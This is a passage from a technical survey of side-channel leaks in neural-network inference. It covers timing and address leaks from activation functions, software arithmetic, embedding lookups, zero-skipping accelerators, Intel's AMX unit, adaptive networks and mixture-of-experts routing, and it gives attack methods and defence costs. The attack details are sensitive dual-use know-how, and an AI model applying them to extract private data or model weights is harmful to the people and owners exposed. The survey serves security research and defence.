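The method is much less effective on deeper layers, because the attacker can reach them only through the layers before them. A sigmoid's output never exceeds 1, so the attacker can't easily push the next neuron's total up to 88. On a second network that used sigmoids, the researchers recovered the first layer but only partial information about the next. The fast search also requires very large inputs, so a program can prevent it by rescaling its inputs. Intel's newer AEX-Notify feature blocks single-stepping for enclaves that opt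 in, but the operating system can still watch page faults.

Spielman and colleagues also surveyed the code that several libraries run. ReLU, the weak point in the 2018 and 2021 attacks, leaked in only one of the builds they checked, TensorFlow Lite Micro with compiler optimisation switched off. Large libraries often use vector instructions, which process several numbers at once and work best without branches. But PyTorch's sigmoid called the system's ordinary exponential function and leaked. Its softmax, which turns final scores into probabilities, avoided the leak only if the processor reported support for AVX vector instructions. Inside an enclave, that report comes through the operating system, so a hostile operating system can report AVX as unavailable and force the program to use the leaky version.

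The safe results were side effects of optimising for speed. The same source code for TensorFlow Lite Micro's ReLU compiled to a conditional move with one compiler setting and to a jump with another.

### Arithmetic that takes longer for some numbers

Even code without branches can leak information if its arithmetic takes varying amounts of time. A floating-point number has the form $\pm 1.m \times 2^e$, where $1.m$ is a binary fraction between 1 and 2, called the mantissa, and $e$ is the exponent. The three small processors that Maji and colleagues tested have no circuits for floating-point arithmetic, so a software routine performs it in many steps.

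On the ATmega328P, multiplication time depended on the mantissas of both numbers but not on their exponents. Maji and colleagues timed every combination of 128 input mantissas and 128 weight mantissas. Each weight mantissa had its own pattern of durations across the inputs, so an attacker could record the pattern for an unknown weight and look up its mantissa. The attacker could then find the exponents by watching for the change in ReLU's timing, up to a common factor that does not affect which class the network chooses.

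The private inputs also leaked. Before multiplying a pixel value, the software converts it to floating point by dividing it by 128 and then doubling the result until it is at least 1. A pixel value of 200 needs no doublings and a value of 3 needs six, so the conversion time reveals the exponent. Maji and colleagues combined this with the multiplication times to reconstruct photographs. The conversion leaked almost nothing on the Cortex-M0+ and nothing on the RISC-V chip, so the inputs were much harder to recover on those two chips.

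Some networks also divide each pixel value by 255 before the first layer. A software division routine subtracts the divisor only when the next binary digit of the answer is 1, and these subtractions were visible in the power trace. The RISC-V chip has a hardware divider that always takes 32 cycles, which removes the leak. Dropping the division and scaling the first layer's parameters instead also removes it.

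To make multiplication constant-time, Maji and colleagues gave all the weights in a layer the same exponent. For example, $1.5 \times 2^0$ and $-1.25 \times 2^{-2}$ become 1.5 and −0.3125, which the chip can multiply as whole numbers with a fixed scale. Multiplications took about twice as long on the ATmega328P, but additions became simpler and the weights took up a quarter less memory. The change addressed only timing, and correlation power analysis still recovered a weight from the multiplication.

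These measurements are for floating-point arithmetic done in software on very small chips. A processor with floating-point hardware doesn't need those routines, and a network that uses only 8-bit integers avoids floating-point arithmetic. But floating-point hardware can also leak information through timing. The smallest positive normal 32-bit floating-point number is $2^{-126}$, or about $1.2 \times 10^{-38}$. Below that, the format drops the leading 1 and stores a subnormal number, and some processors take longer to calculate with these. An attacker who can push a product into or out of the subnormal range learns something about the product's size.

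Spielman and colleagues describe a 2020 attack by Gongye, Fei and Wahl that used the delays caused by subnormal numbers on certain x86 processors, the family used in most PCs and servers, to recover entire networks in some cases. Gongye and colleagues assumed precise timings for each layer and did not say whether the attack worked against widely used libraries. Many processors have a setting that treats subnormals as zero, which removes this delay but introduces a tiny error.

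### Tables indexed by the input

Language models have a data-dependent address at their very first step. To get the list of numbers that represents a token, called its embedding, the model reads one row of a large table. If the table starts at address $A$ and each row holds 768 numbers of 4 bytes, token number $k$ has its row at

$$A + 3072k.$$

Anyone who sees the address can calculate the token. Recommendation systems use similar tables for facts about their users. In *Efficient Memory Side-Channel Protection for Embedding Generation in Machine Learning*, Umar, Marathe and colleagues (2025) describe an advertising dataset whose gender table has one row for male and one for female. They demonstrated an attack on a recommendation model's table lookups inside an SGX enclave. In the datasets they studied, each row was larger than a cache line, so an attacker who could identify the cache line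 could identify the row.

Privado's conditional moves can't fix this on their own, because each lookup must still read a row, and which row it reads is the secret. The simplest solution is to read the entire table every time and keep only the row that is needed. With 50,000 rows of 3,072 bytes, this means reading about 154 megabytes for each token. A more elaborate method, oblivious RAM, shuffles and re-encrypts the stored data at each access so that the addresses reveal almost nothing. Umar and colleagues found that it made lookups about 40 times slower on average for recommendation models and 200 times slower for a language model reading a 256-token prompt.

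One proposed defence is to calculate each token's embedding instead of looking it up. In a method called Deep Hash Embedding, hash functions turn the token's number into several other numbers, and a few fully connected layers turn those into the embedding. The operations and memory addresses are the same for every token. Calculating the embedding is usually slower than an unprotected lookup, which is why few systems do it, but it can be faster than a protected one.

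Umar and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and trained the model further to adapt it. The adapted model predicted text about as well as the original and ran 2–5% slower. It was up to 1.32 times as fast as oblivious RAM at reading prompts and up to 1.07 times as fast at generating text. For recommendation models, scanning small tables in full and calculating the embeddings for large ones worked best, and was up to 3.08 times as fast as oblivious RAM overall. The drawback for language models is that the owner has to modify and retrain the model, whereas a conditional move changes only the code.

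### A worked repair for five activation functions

In *A Constant-Time Implementation Methodology for Activation Functions on Microcontrollers*, Tyvodar, Rechberger and colleagues (2026) aimed to hide both the input and which activation function a network uses, which is part of its architecture. They used an Arm Cortex-M4, a small processor with floating-point hardware, running at 84 MHz. Without protection, ReLU took about 12 clock cycles, sigmoid about 221 and tanh about 403. The times for sigmoid and tanh also varied with the input.

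They first tested random delays as a defence. The delays made the three functions impossible to tell apart by eye, but the average durations were still 10.0 microseconds for ReLU, 12.4 for sigmoid and 14.5 for tanh. The researchers defeated the defence with a template attack. They ran each known function 10,000 times to estimate its mean duration $\mu_c$ and variance $\sigma_c^2$. Then they scored each candidate function $c$ against $n$ new measurements $t_i$ from an unknown one. Written as a penalty for a poor fit, the score is

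$$D_c = 2n\ln\sigma_c + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{t_i-\mu_c}{\sigma_c}\right)^2.$$

The lowest penalty identifies the function. The paper reports that the correct score became distinguishable from the others after about 2,000 measurements, but the averages suggest that far fewer could be enough. Each duration had a standard deviation of about 4.5 microseconds, so the mean of 100 runs has a standard error of about 0.45 microseconds, well below the gaps of more than 2 microseconds between the functions.

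Their own defence removes the differences. It approximates tanh with a fixed series of additions and multiplications and one division:

$$\tanh x \approx \frac{x\,(135135 + 17325x^2 + 378x^4 + x^6)}{135135 + 62370x^2 + 3150x^4 + 28x^6}.$$

Sigmoid can reuse this calculation because it equals $\frac12 + \frac12\tanh(x/2)$. So can Swish, which is $x$ times the sigmoid of $x$, and GELU, which is common in transformers and has a standard approximation based on tanh.

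The approximation becomes inaccurate for large inputs, where the true value of tanh is very close to 1 or −1. The switch to those limits comes at $|x| \approx 4.97$, the point at which both options have the same error. An ordinary program would use a branch there. Tyvodar and colleagues calculate both candidates, $a$ and $b$, and turn the result of the comparison into a mask $m$ of 32 ones or 32 zeros. They then combine the candidates bit by bit:

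$$r = (m \wedge a) \vee (\lnot m \wedge b).$$

The result is $a$ if $m$ is all ones and $b$ if $m$ is all zeros. ReLU needs far less computation than the others, so dummy arithmetic was added to make it take as long.

ReLU, sigmoid and tanh then took 88 cycles for every tested input from −8 to 8, in steps of 0.01. With GELU and Swish included, all five took 108 cycles for every tested input from −500 to 500. Sigmoid and tanh ran faster than their standard versions, while ReLU ran several times slower. The slowdown is needed only to hide which function is running, since a branch-free ReLU already hides the input. The largest error was about 0.0001 for tanh and 0.001 for Swish.

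The wide test included only seven inputs between −3.6 and 3.6, the region where the GELU approximation applies, because the test used whole-number steps. The researchers also inspected the compiled code and checked that it had no branches, which is stronger evidence.

That check has to be repeated for each build. When the researchers used ordinary conditional expressions for the switch to the limits, the compiled code did not run in constant time, so they wrote out the masks explicitly. The masks remained in the compiled code at three levels of compiler optimisation. But the researchers warn that unoptimised builds are unsuitable, and that link-time optimisation, which reworks a whole program at once, may put the branches back. They tested individual functions and not a complete network.

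### What processor makers promise

Inspecting the compiled code shows which instructions will run, but only the processor's maker can guarantee that an instruction's duration does not depend on its operands. Newer Arm processors have a data-independent timing (DIT) setting that a program can switch on for itself. When it is on, the time a load or store takes must not depend on the value moved, and the time taken by a listed set of other instructions must not depend on the values in their registers. The guarantee does not cover timing that depends on the address, so DIT does not protect an embedding lookup. The Cortex-M4 predates DIT, so developers must rely on measurements and documented cycle counts.

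Intel also publishes a list of instructions whose timing does not depend on their operands. On many of its newer processors, the guarantee holds only in a special mode that the operating system must switch on.

Processor guarantees of data-independent timing were designed mainly for cryptography, which relies on integer and logical operations. Neural networks often use floating-point multiply-adds, and some processors have matrix instructions that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. A developer can't assume that a general data-independent timing mode covers either kind of instruction. To show that a network's timing doesn't depend on its data on an Arm, Intel or AMD processor, the developer needs a guarantee for the exact instructions that the network's library uses on that model of chip.

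## What does hardware that skips zeros reveal?

The timing argument for fixed networks assumes that a multiply-add takes the same time whatever numbers go into it. This doesn't hold for some accelerators, which are designed to finish sooner by skipping multiplications by zero, since the result is always zero. Their running time then depends on how many of the numbers are zero.

Neural networks produce many zeros because ReLU replaces negative totals with zero. If a layer's totals fall evenly on either side of zero, half its outputs will be zero. In *Sparsity Turns Adversarial*, Krithivasan, Sen and Raghunathan (2020) measured activation sparsity, the share of a layer's outputs that are zero for a given input, and found that it ranged from 48% to 74% in four image-recognition networks.

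The share of zeros also changes from image to image. Over 500 CIFAR-10 photographs, the sparsity of one network varied by nearly 6%, and its running time on Cnvlutin, an accelerator that skips zeros, varied by nearly 10%. Anyone who supplies the input can widen this range. Krithivasan and colleagues adjusted images slightly so that fewer activations were zero while the network still chose the same class. The adjusted images took 1.12 to 1.59 times as long to process as the originals.

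### Skipping and gating

Chip designers can use zeros to save energy in two ways, but only zero-skipping also saves time. It sends the hardware straight to the next pair of numbers that needs multiplying. With zero-gating, the multiplier sits idle for the cycle it would have spent on the zero. *SparseMap* (2025), a framework for designing such accelerators, gives the research chip Eyeriss as an example of gating, and Eyeriss V2 and SCNN as examples of skipping.

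Gating needs little hardware, something like a single AND gate according to *HighLight* (2023), an accelerator design. Skipping needs extra circuits to find the next useful pair. According to *Sparseloop* (2022), a tool for modelling these chips, a poor implementation of skipping can use more time and energy than it saves. Skipping hardware also performs badly on data without zeros. SCNN ran such data at 79% of the speed of an ordinary accelerator and used 33% more energy, according to the survey *Hardware Acceleration of Sparse and Irregular Tensor Computations of ML Models* (2020).

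A chip that only gates zeros keeps the fixed timing of an ordinary one, but its power draw depends more on the data. The same survey reports that gating cut the power of Eyeriss's processing elements by 45%. That saving comes from cycles in which an operand is zero, so someone with a power probe may find zeros easier to spot on a gated chip than on one that multiplies them.

### Counting the ink

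The digit reader with 784 inputs, 128 hidden neurons and 10 outputs shows what skipping gives away. Suppose the background of each image consists of exact zeros. An image with 150 non-zero pixels then needs

$$150 \times 128 = 19{,}200$$

multiplications in the first layer, and an image with 100 needs 12,800. Without skipping, both need 100,352. At 100 million multiplications a second, the two images take 192 and 128 microseconds, so the running time of the first layer is a measure of how much ink is on the page.

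The second layer adds 10 multiplications for every hidden neuron whose output is not zero. With $n_0$ non-zero pixels and $n_1$ active hidden neurons, the total is

$$128\,n_0 + 10\,n_1.$$

An observer who works out a total of 19,800 from the running time can solve this equation for whole numbers. The only two solutions are 150 pixels with 60 active neurons and 145 pixels with 124. The first is far more likely, because the second would require almost all of the 128 hidden neurons to be active. On a machine without noise, the observer can therefore infer both numbers from a single running time.

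Even so, a count reveals little about the shape of the digit. An image can have from 0 to 784 non-zero pixels, so the count carries less than 10 bits of information, while a map of which pixels are non-zero takes 784 bits. To get the map, the observer has to time individual multiplications. Maji and colleagues did this in their 2021 study of small processors, using a network that did not fetch the weights for a zero input. They used the timing to tell zero pixels from non-zero ones, and recovered images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, reasonably well.

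The method recovers a silhouette, and it does not work on ordinary photographs, because few of their pixels are exactly zero. A developer can also hide the background of a digit by subtracting a constant from every pixel before the first layer, so that black is no longer stored as zero. This loses the time saved by skipping zeros in the first layer, and it does not hide the zeros that ReLU creates later.

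### Zeros in the weights

Weights can also be zero, often because developers prune a trained network by setting its less important weights to zero. These zeros are in the same places for every input, so Krithivasan and colleagues call them static sparsity, as opposed to the dynamic sparsity of activations, whose zeros change with the input.

If a developer prunes three quarters of the 100,352 weights in the digit reader's first layer and the chip skips them, every image takes 25,088 multiplications. The time doesn't depend on the image, but it reveals how many weights are left. An observer who can time each neuron separately learns how many weights each one has left. Since the formal definition treats weights as secret, this chip does not meet it. The owner can make the chip meet the definition, without stopping the leak, by declaring the positions of the zeros public, along with the layer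 sizes, and keeping only the remaining values secret.

Structured pruning leaves a fixed pattern of non-zero weights, such as exactly two in every group of four, so every network with the same layer sizes and pattern needs the same number of multiplications. *HighLight* uses patterns of this kind for speed, because they make it easier to divide the work evenly among the chip's multipliers. The positions of the non-zero weights still determine which inputs the chip selects. Two weights can occupy four places in six ways, so an observer of addresses might learn up to $\log_2 6 \approx 2.6$ bits per group that total time does not reveal.

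| What the chip skips | First-layer multiplications, 150 non-zero pixels | First-layer multiplications, 100 non-zero pixels | What the count reveals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing, or gates zeros only | 100,352 | 100,352 | Layer size |
| Pruned weights, three quarters of the total | 25,088 | 25,088 | Number of non-zero weights |
| Pruned weights, two in every four | 50,176 | 50,176 | Layer size |
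| Zero activations | 19,200 | 12,800 | Number of non-zero pixels |

Only the last row exposes the input. Skipping zero activations is a form of dynamic pruning, and the timing claim for GuardNN, the secure accelerator described earlier, assumes that no dynamic pruning is used.

### Reading the size of compressed data

Accelerators that skip zeros usually also compress their data, storing only the non-zero values and their positions. The amount of data a layer writes to memory then reveals how many of its outputs are non-zero. Encryption does not hide this, because it leaves the amount of data unchanged.

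*SparseLock* (Shrivastava and Sarangi, 2023) reviews an attack called HuffDuff that uses these sizes to work out a convolutional network's architecture. The attacker submits images that are blank except for one pixel and moves the pixel from place to place. In a single row of pixels, with a filter of five non-zero weights, a pixel in the middle affects five outputs. A pixel at the edge affects only three, because part of the filter hangs over the end. As the pixel moves inwards, the number of non-zero outputs goes 3, 4, 5, 5, 5. With a filter of three weights, it goes 2, 3, 3, 3. The attacker can therefore work out the filter's width from the point where the count levels off.

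Shrivastava and Sarangi reproduced the effect on a small five-layer network, where it was clearest in the first layer and weakened in later ones. The attacker must choose the inputs and watch the traffic between the chip and its memory, so a remote client who can only measure response times could not carry out the attack. Some older defences disguise a network by padding its layers with extra zeros, but this fails here because the number of non-zero values stays the same.

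SparseLock's defence packs compressed and encrypted blocks into fixed-size bins and always fetches a whole bin. Shrivastava and Sarangi report that it performs about 47% better than the closest competing secure design. They support its secrecy with statistical tests that found very little leakage, which is a weaker guarantee than identical traces.

### Zeros in Intel's matrix unit

Timing also depends on data values in a mainstream server processor. Intel's recent Xeon chips contain Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX), a unit in each core that multiplies small matrices. In *THOR*, Dizani, Ghanbari and colleagues (2025) timed a program with 1,000 AMX multiplications, changing the share of zeros in the matrices but not the instructions. The program took an average of 54,005 cycles with no zeros, 45,953 with half zeros and 38,747 with all zeros.

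They used the difference to find the zero weights in a network with a single layer. The attacker was an ordinary user on the same server who sent inputs to the network and timed its responses. Each round of the attack had four steps:

1. Generate a random input in which some of the 64 entries are zero, and a second input with zeros and non-zeros swapped.
2. Time the network on both. An input takes longer if more of its non-zero entries line up with non-zero weights.
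3. If the times differ by more than a set threshold, keep the slower input and discard the other. Otherwise discard both.
4. For each of the 64 positions, record whether the kept input had a zero there.

A zero weight has no effect on the time, so the input value at its position should be non-zero in about half of the kept inputs. If 33 of the 64 weights are non-zero and the timing is free of noise, the value at each of their positions should be non-zero in about 57% of the kept inputs. Telling 57% from 50% for every weight at once takes many rounds, and real timings are noisy. The attack classified 60% of the weights correctly after 5 minutes and all 64 after 50 minutes. It revealed which weights were zero, but not the values of the others.

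Dizani and colleagues cautiously attribute the differences to a "zero-skipping-like mechanism". They could measure them clearly only when AMX was in what they call a cold state, after a period without use. A unit that simply skipped multiplications should save time in any state, so something else may be involved. They suspected that AMX has its own clock, whose speed rises in steps to match the rest of the processor, and found that the time this took also depended on the operands. The effect persisted when they fixed the processor's frequency.

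Whatever the cause, a static graph running on a cold AMX unit does not have data-independent timing. The researchers propose keeping the unit warm at all times, which increased power consumption by 2.59% to 12.33%. Intel confirmed the findings.

### Private records from the reply time

The THOR attack requires an account on the server, but *FEATUREBLEED* (Asher, Dizani and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that a remote client can carry out. It targets services that add private information to each request. For example, an insurer might send a patient's number to a medical decision service, which looks up the patient's last operation, feeds it to a network along with other data, and returns only a decision. The insurer is never told what the operation was, but the operation affects how many activations are zero, and therefore how long the network takes.

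The attacker collects response times for people whose records they already know, and trains a classifier to predict the private attribute from those times. They then send a request about the target and give the classifier the response time. Asher and colleagues tested this on hospital records from Texas (Texas-100X), CT scans labelled by organ (OrganAMNIST) and census data (Census-19). They ran the hospital network on Intel's vector instructions (AVX), on AMX and on NVIDIA's A100, a data-centre graphics chip.

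| Private attribute in Texas-100X | AVX | AMX | A100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Surgical procedure (10 types) | 60.98% | 61.06% | 70.30% |
| Sex | 58.19% | 61.63% | 66.25% |
| Ethnicity | 74.57% | 74.86% | 80.07% |
| Race | 23.15% | 20.89% | 43.57% |
| Source of admission | 41.40% | 43.77% | 50.87% |

Accuracy averaged 25% for the 11 organs in OrganAMNIST and 45% for the five marital statuses in Census-19, compared with 9% and 20% for random guessing. It varied widely within each dataset. For surgical procedures, it was 99% for caesareans and 98% for prostate operations but only 24% for operations on blood vessels. The paper's headline figure, an "adversarial advantage" of 98.87 percentage points, is for caesareans and uses a rescaled measure on which perfect accuracy counts as 100. Without rescaling, the improvement over random guessing among ten procedures is 89 points.

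### How much of the accuracy came from timing?

These figures reflect more than the timing leak. The classifier also received the person's non-sensitive data and the label the service returned, and Asher and colleagues do not report how well it did without the response times. The likelihood of the two procedures it identified best depends heavily on the patient's sex. If sex and age were among the non-sensitive data, a classifier could have recognised many caesareans without the response times. Random guessing is also a weak baseline when some answers are much more common than others.

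Comparing the three kinds of hardware gives a rough lower bound on how much the timings added to the classifier's accuracy. This assumes that the classifier had the same records and the same extra data each time. More information should not make a classifier much worse, so the extra data alone can hardly have given more than the lowest of the three accuracies. For race, the lowest accuracy is 20.89% and the A100's is 43.57%, so the A100's timings seem to have added at least 22 points. For surgical procedures, they seem to have added at least 9 points, and the remaining 61% could have come from timing, the other data or both.

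A separate experiment on network size gives better evidence. Asher and colleagues measured how far apart the response times of two classes were, using Cohen's $d$, which is the difference between the two means divided by the standard deviation. If the times follow bell curves of equal width and the classes are equally common, the best possible cut-off between them classifies a share

$$\Phi(d/2)$$

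of cases correctly, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a network with $d = 0.95$, the formula gives 68%, and the reported accuracy was 70%. For $d = 4.78$ it gives 99.2%, and the reported accuracy was 99.4%. All 12 networks in the experiment come within about five points of the formula, so timing can account for nearly all of the accuracy there.

The leak generally grew with the width of the network. With four layers, the attack's accuracy was 50.1% for layers of 8 neurons, about chance, 63.4% for 128 neurons and 99.4% for 512. The paper calls this growth linear, but accuracy dipped to 61.6% at 256 neurons. Adding layers raised accuracy up to a depth of five, then slightly lowered it.

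The attack's success across a real network depends on the timing noise. Asher and colleagues report differences of 20,000 to 30,000 clock cycles between classes, or about 10 to 15 microseconds on a 2 GHz processor. In *GATEBLEED*, Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues (2025) measured noise with a standard deviation of about 30,000 cycles on a busy network with a single hop between client and server. With that much noise, a single reply would be weak evidence of the class. But the attacker can repeat a request, and averaging 100 replies would reduce the noise to about 3,000 cycles. A connection across the internet would usually be noisier and need more repetitions.

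Asher and colleagues attribute the leak to zero-skipping. Part of their evidence is that AMX uses less energy when its operands are zero, but zero-gating would also have this effect, and so would an ordinary multiplier, because fewer of its bits change when the operands are zero. They also report that the timing differences on the A100 persisted with frequency scaling locked, which is evidence against clock speed changes as the cause.

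### The cost of hiding the zeros

Intel and NVIDIA confirmed the FEATUREBLEED findings. They told the researchers that they could not guarantee privacy against such attacks, because the timing differences are inherent in optimisations that make their products fast. They recommended software defences.

Asher and colleagues estimate that disabling zero-skipping would increase the energy of each AMX operation by up to 25%, based on measurements of 12 nanojoules for an operation on zeros and 15 for one on non-zero numbers. The full increase would therefore apply only if every operand were zero. They also say that inference would take twice as long, which is hard to reconcile with the THOR measurements, in which matrices without zeros took only 39% longer than all-zero matrices.

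Their preferred defence is padding, in which the service holds back every reply until the longest possible inference would have finished. On the Texas records, where 80–90% of activations were zero, padding added an average of 7.24% to the response time across the three kinds of hardware. It uses almost no extra energy because the processor is idle during the wait.

The longest time is hard to choose. A developer who takes it from ordinary requests may set it too low, since Krithivasan and colleagues could make an inference take up to 1.59 times as long by adjusting the image. Any request that overruns the limit gets a late reply, which leaks timing information again. A limit that allowed for such inputs would add more than 7.24% overhead. Padding also hides only the time of the reply, so a power probe could still show when the processor finished computing and began to wait.

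### When the matrix unit was last used

Padding can also sometimes fail against a program running on the same processor core. GATEBLEED relies on power gating, which cuts the power to a circuit that has been idle for a while and is unrelated to zero-gating. Kalyanapu and colleagues found that a single AMX multiplication takes about 50 cycles if the unit was used very recently, and about 600, 6,000, 9,000 or 20,000 cycles after increasingly long idle periods. The processor's power draw fell in matching steps, from 142.08 to 138.49 watts. Changing the operands did not affect the five levels, so zeros are not the cause.

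This makes GATEBLEED a much smaller threat to a fixed network than THOR is. The time since the last multiplication is part of the machine's state, and a fixed network leaves the machine in the same state for every input as long as each step takes the same time. A spy who times their own AMX instructions can tell when the network is running but learns nothing about its data. The spy could learn something about the data if the network decides during a run whether to use the matrix unit, or if the software runs only the active neurons.

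Kalyanapu and colleagues demonstrated this on a six-layer digit classifier that stops after two layers if it is confident enough. They made short and full runs take essentially the same total time, so that an observer could not tell them apart by response time. But the matrix unit powered down after a short run's two layers, which slowed the spy's next AMX multiplication. In 20,000 trials, the spy distinguished short runs from full ones with 99.72% accuracy.

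Networks also tend to be more confident about examples from their training data, so an early stop suggests that an input was one of them. On a transformer, the attack identified training examples with 81% accuracy. In a follow-up article, *GATEBLEED*, Kalyanapu, Asher and colleagues (2026) call this an upper bound for their model and noise level.

Intel confirmed the problem, and Lenovo released a firmware update in June 2024. According to the follow-up article, the update removes only the two deepest power states, which partly blocks remote attacks but leaves attacks from the same core intact. The researchers measured the cost of three stronger measures:

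- Keeping AMX warm all the time adds up to 12% to power consumption.
- Keeping it cold all the time makes programs take 35% longer.
- Resetting it whenever the processor switches between programs costs less than 2% in power and speed at fewer than 10 switches a second. At close to 1,000 switches a second, it costs 11.6% in power and 30% in speed.

Keeping AMX warm should also prevent the THOR attack, whereas keeping it cold would leave it in the state where zeros affect timing most clearly.

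Power gating may well become more common. The follow-up article cites ReGate, a 2025 design for neural-network chips that saves up to 32.8% of their power while reducing their speed by only 0.5%. Kalyanapu and colleagues leave open whether other matrix units built into processors leak in the same way.

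## Which network designs choose their computation according to the input?

A chip that skips zeros makes the running time of a fixed network depend on its data. In an adaptive network, the list of operations depends on the data too. The input determines how much of the network runs during inference, or which part, so that easy inputs need less computation. Constant-time instructions can't make such a network data-independent, because different inputs still lead to different instructions or addresses.

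An early-exit network has small extra classifiers part-way through, and it stops at the first one whose class probabilities are concentrated enough on one class. The running time shows which exit an image took. Branchy-AlexNet has three exits, so this gives at most $\log_2 3 \approx 1.6$ bits of information. A more detailed trace adds little, since every image that leaves by the same exit has gone through the same layers.

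Cascades work similarly, using a series of networks. RANet first classifies a low-resolution version of an image, and passes the image to a higher-resolution network only if the result is too uncertain.

Other designs skip layers in the middle. In SkipNet, a small gate decides whether to run the next block of layers, while BlockDrop uses a separate network to choose all the blocks at the start. Two images can therefore use the same number of blocks but different combinations of them. One version of BlockDrop with 54 blocks used 469 different combinations. If all blocks take equally long, the total time reveals only the number of blocks that ran, which has at most 55 possible values. A power trace or a record of memory addresses could show which blocks ran.

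Dynamic pruning selects which neurons or channels to compute for each input. If the network always keeps the same number, the total time may not change, but the addresses of the weights it reads still depend on the input. Mixture-of-experts routing and skipping inactive neurons, both used in language models, also leak mainly through addresses.

| Design | What total time can reveal | What a finer trace can add |
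| --- | --- | --- |
| Early exit | Which exit the input took | Little |
| Cascade | How many networks ran | Little |
| Skipped layers | Roughly how many blocks ran | Which blocks |
| Dynamic pruning | How many neurons or channels ran, if the number varies | Which neurons or channels |
| Mixture of experts | For one token, little; for many, how unevenly they were spread | Which experts |
| Skipping inactive neurons | Roughly how many neurons were active | Which neurons |

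### Guessing a diagnosis from the response time

In *Timing Channels in Adaptive Neural Networks*, Akinsanya and Brennan (2024) were the first to show that adaptive networks leak information about their inputs through timing. They tested six designs: two with early exits (Branchy-AlexNet and Shallow-Deep Networks), two cascades (RANet and MSDNet) and two that skip layers (BlockDrop and SkipNet). The four datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, photographs of skin moles, and faces labelled by age group.

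The attacker in this study is another client of the same service, on the same local network as the victim. They can see when the victim's encrypted request leaves and when the reply arrives. Beforehand, they submit images with known labels and train a small neural network to predict the label from the response time. They also sort the response times into clusters, because some are more revealing than others.

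Branchy-AlexNet's early exits recognised benign moles more readily than malignant ones, so a fast reply suggested a benign mole. The attacker guessed correctly for 82.6% of the images in the fastest cluster, compared with 50% for random guessing. That cluster contained 27% of the images, and the attacker's accuracy over all the images was 70.4%. With RANet, the fastest cluster contained 23% of the images, and the attacker guessed correctly for 95% of them.

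The paper's headline result, a 9.89-fold gain over random guessing, comes from a single cluster containing 4.8% of the images for BlockDrop on CIFAR-10. Guesses in that cluster were right 98.9% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. Over all the images, accuracy was 25.9%, a 2.6-fold gain. Some clusters are too small to support any conclusion. For example, a perfect score for BlockDrop on CIFAR-100 is based on 0.04% of the test images, or about four photographs.

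Akinsanya and Brennan also ran the attack on three fixed networks, AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-110. Its accuracy was 47–50% for the moles and 32–35% for the three age groups, about the same as random guessing. This is direct evidence that a fixed graph can hide its input from a client on the same local network. But the round-trip time between client and server varied between about 0.5 and 1.8 milliseconds, so the test would probably have missed differences of a few microseconds, such as those from branches in ReLU or max-pooling.

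Changing how confident the network must be before it stops early makes little difference to the overall leak. With a strict threshold, only 0.5% of the mole images fell into RANet's fastest cluster, and the attacker guessed all of those correctly. With a loose threshold, 51% fell into it, and the attacker guessed about 65% of those correctly. Loosening the threshold lowered the attacker's accuracy over all the images only from 70% to 66%. The owner has some choice about whether to expose a few patients almost completely or many patients slightly. Depth mattered more for BlockDrop. A version with 15 blocks used 53 combinations, and the attack's overall accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 10.7%, close to chance.

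To test the attack over the public internet, Akinsanya and Brennan put the service on a Google Cloud server in South Carolina and measured it from New Jersey, about 700 miles away. For Branchy-AlexNet and the skin moles, overall accuracy was 68.2%, almost the same as on the local network, but accuracy for BlockDrop's best cluster on CIFAR-10 fell from 98.9% to 76.1%. The attacker was still on the victim's own network and could see the packets. The timings were also averages of ten runs per image, while a real patient's image would normally be processed only once.

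### The same arithmetic with different weights

Many large language models, including Mixtral, Llama 4 and DeepSeek-R1, use a mixture of experts. In an ordinary transformer, each layer contains a block of fully connected layers that processes every token. A mixture of experts replaces this block with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router, which gives each expert a score for each token. Only the $K$ experts with the highest scores run. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, write the layer's output for a token $x$ as

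$$y = \sum_{e \in S} p_e f_e(x), \qquad |S| = K.$$

Here $S$ is the set of chosen experts, $f_e$ is the computation that expert $e$ performs and $p_e$ is the weight the router gives its result.

DeepSeek-V2-Lite has 64 experts in each of 26 layers and runs six per layer for each token. The experts are the same size, so every token needs the same number of multiply-adds. But the token determines which weights the program reads, and there are about 75 million ways to choose six experts from 64 in each layer. The formal definition of data-independent execution includes memory addresses, so this network doesn't meet it despite its fixed operation count.

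Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, examined how much an observer could learn from these choices alone. They used gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that runs 4 of 32 experts in each of 24 layers. For each token, the choices could in principle carry

$$24 \log_2 \binom{32}{4} \approx 363 \text{ bits}.$$

The model uses some combinations much more than others, which reduces the limit to 206 bits. The true figure is lower still because choices in different layers are related. But identifying one token in the model's vocabulary of 201,088 takes only about 17.6 bits, so the choices could still reveal the token.

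Nuriyev and Kulp ran the model on 100 million tokens of web text, recorded the expert choices and trained networks to reconstruct the text from them. A network given one token's choices at a time identified 63.1% of tokens, while one given the choices for a 32-token passage identified 91.2%. Random errors in the recorded choices reduced the accuracy but did not eliminate the leak.

These figures are for an attacker who already has the choices from every layer and can train on a model from the same family. Someone running one of the machines in a distributed service might see at least some of the choices directly. Anyone else would have to infer them from a side channel.

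### Recovering expert choices from a shared machine

Ding, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MoEcho*, built such side channels for ordinary processors and for graphics chips. What a spy can see depends on whether the model is reading the prompt or writing its reply. While reading, the software gathers all the tokens for one expert, runs that expert, and then moves on to the next. The spy learns only each expert's load, which is the number of tokens it receives. If $S_{i,t}$ is 1 when token $t$ goes to expert $i$ and 0 otherwise, the load for a prompt of $N$ tokens is

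$$L_i = \sum_{t=1}^{N} S_{i,t}.$$

When the model writes, it processes one token at a time, so the spy can learn the exact set of experts for each one.

Even the load on each expert depends on the prompt's topic. Ding and colleagues compared expert loads for prompts about different illnesses, using the $t$-test with the usual threshold of 4.5. The loads of 353 of DeepSeek-V2-Lite's 1,664 experts differed between prompts about the common cold and prompts about haemophilia, and those of 85 experts differed between liver cancer and colon cancer.

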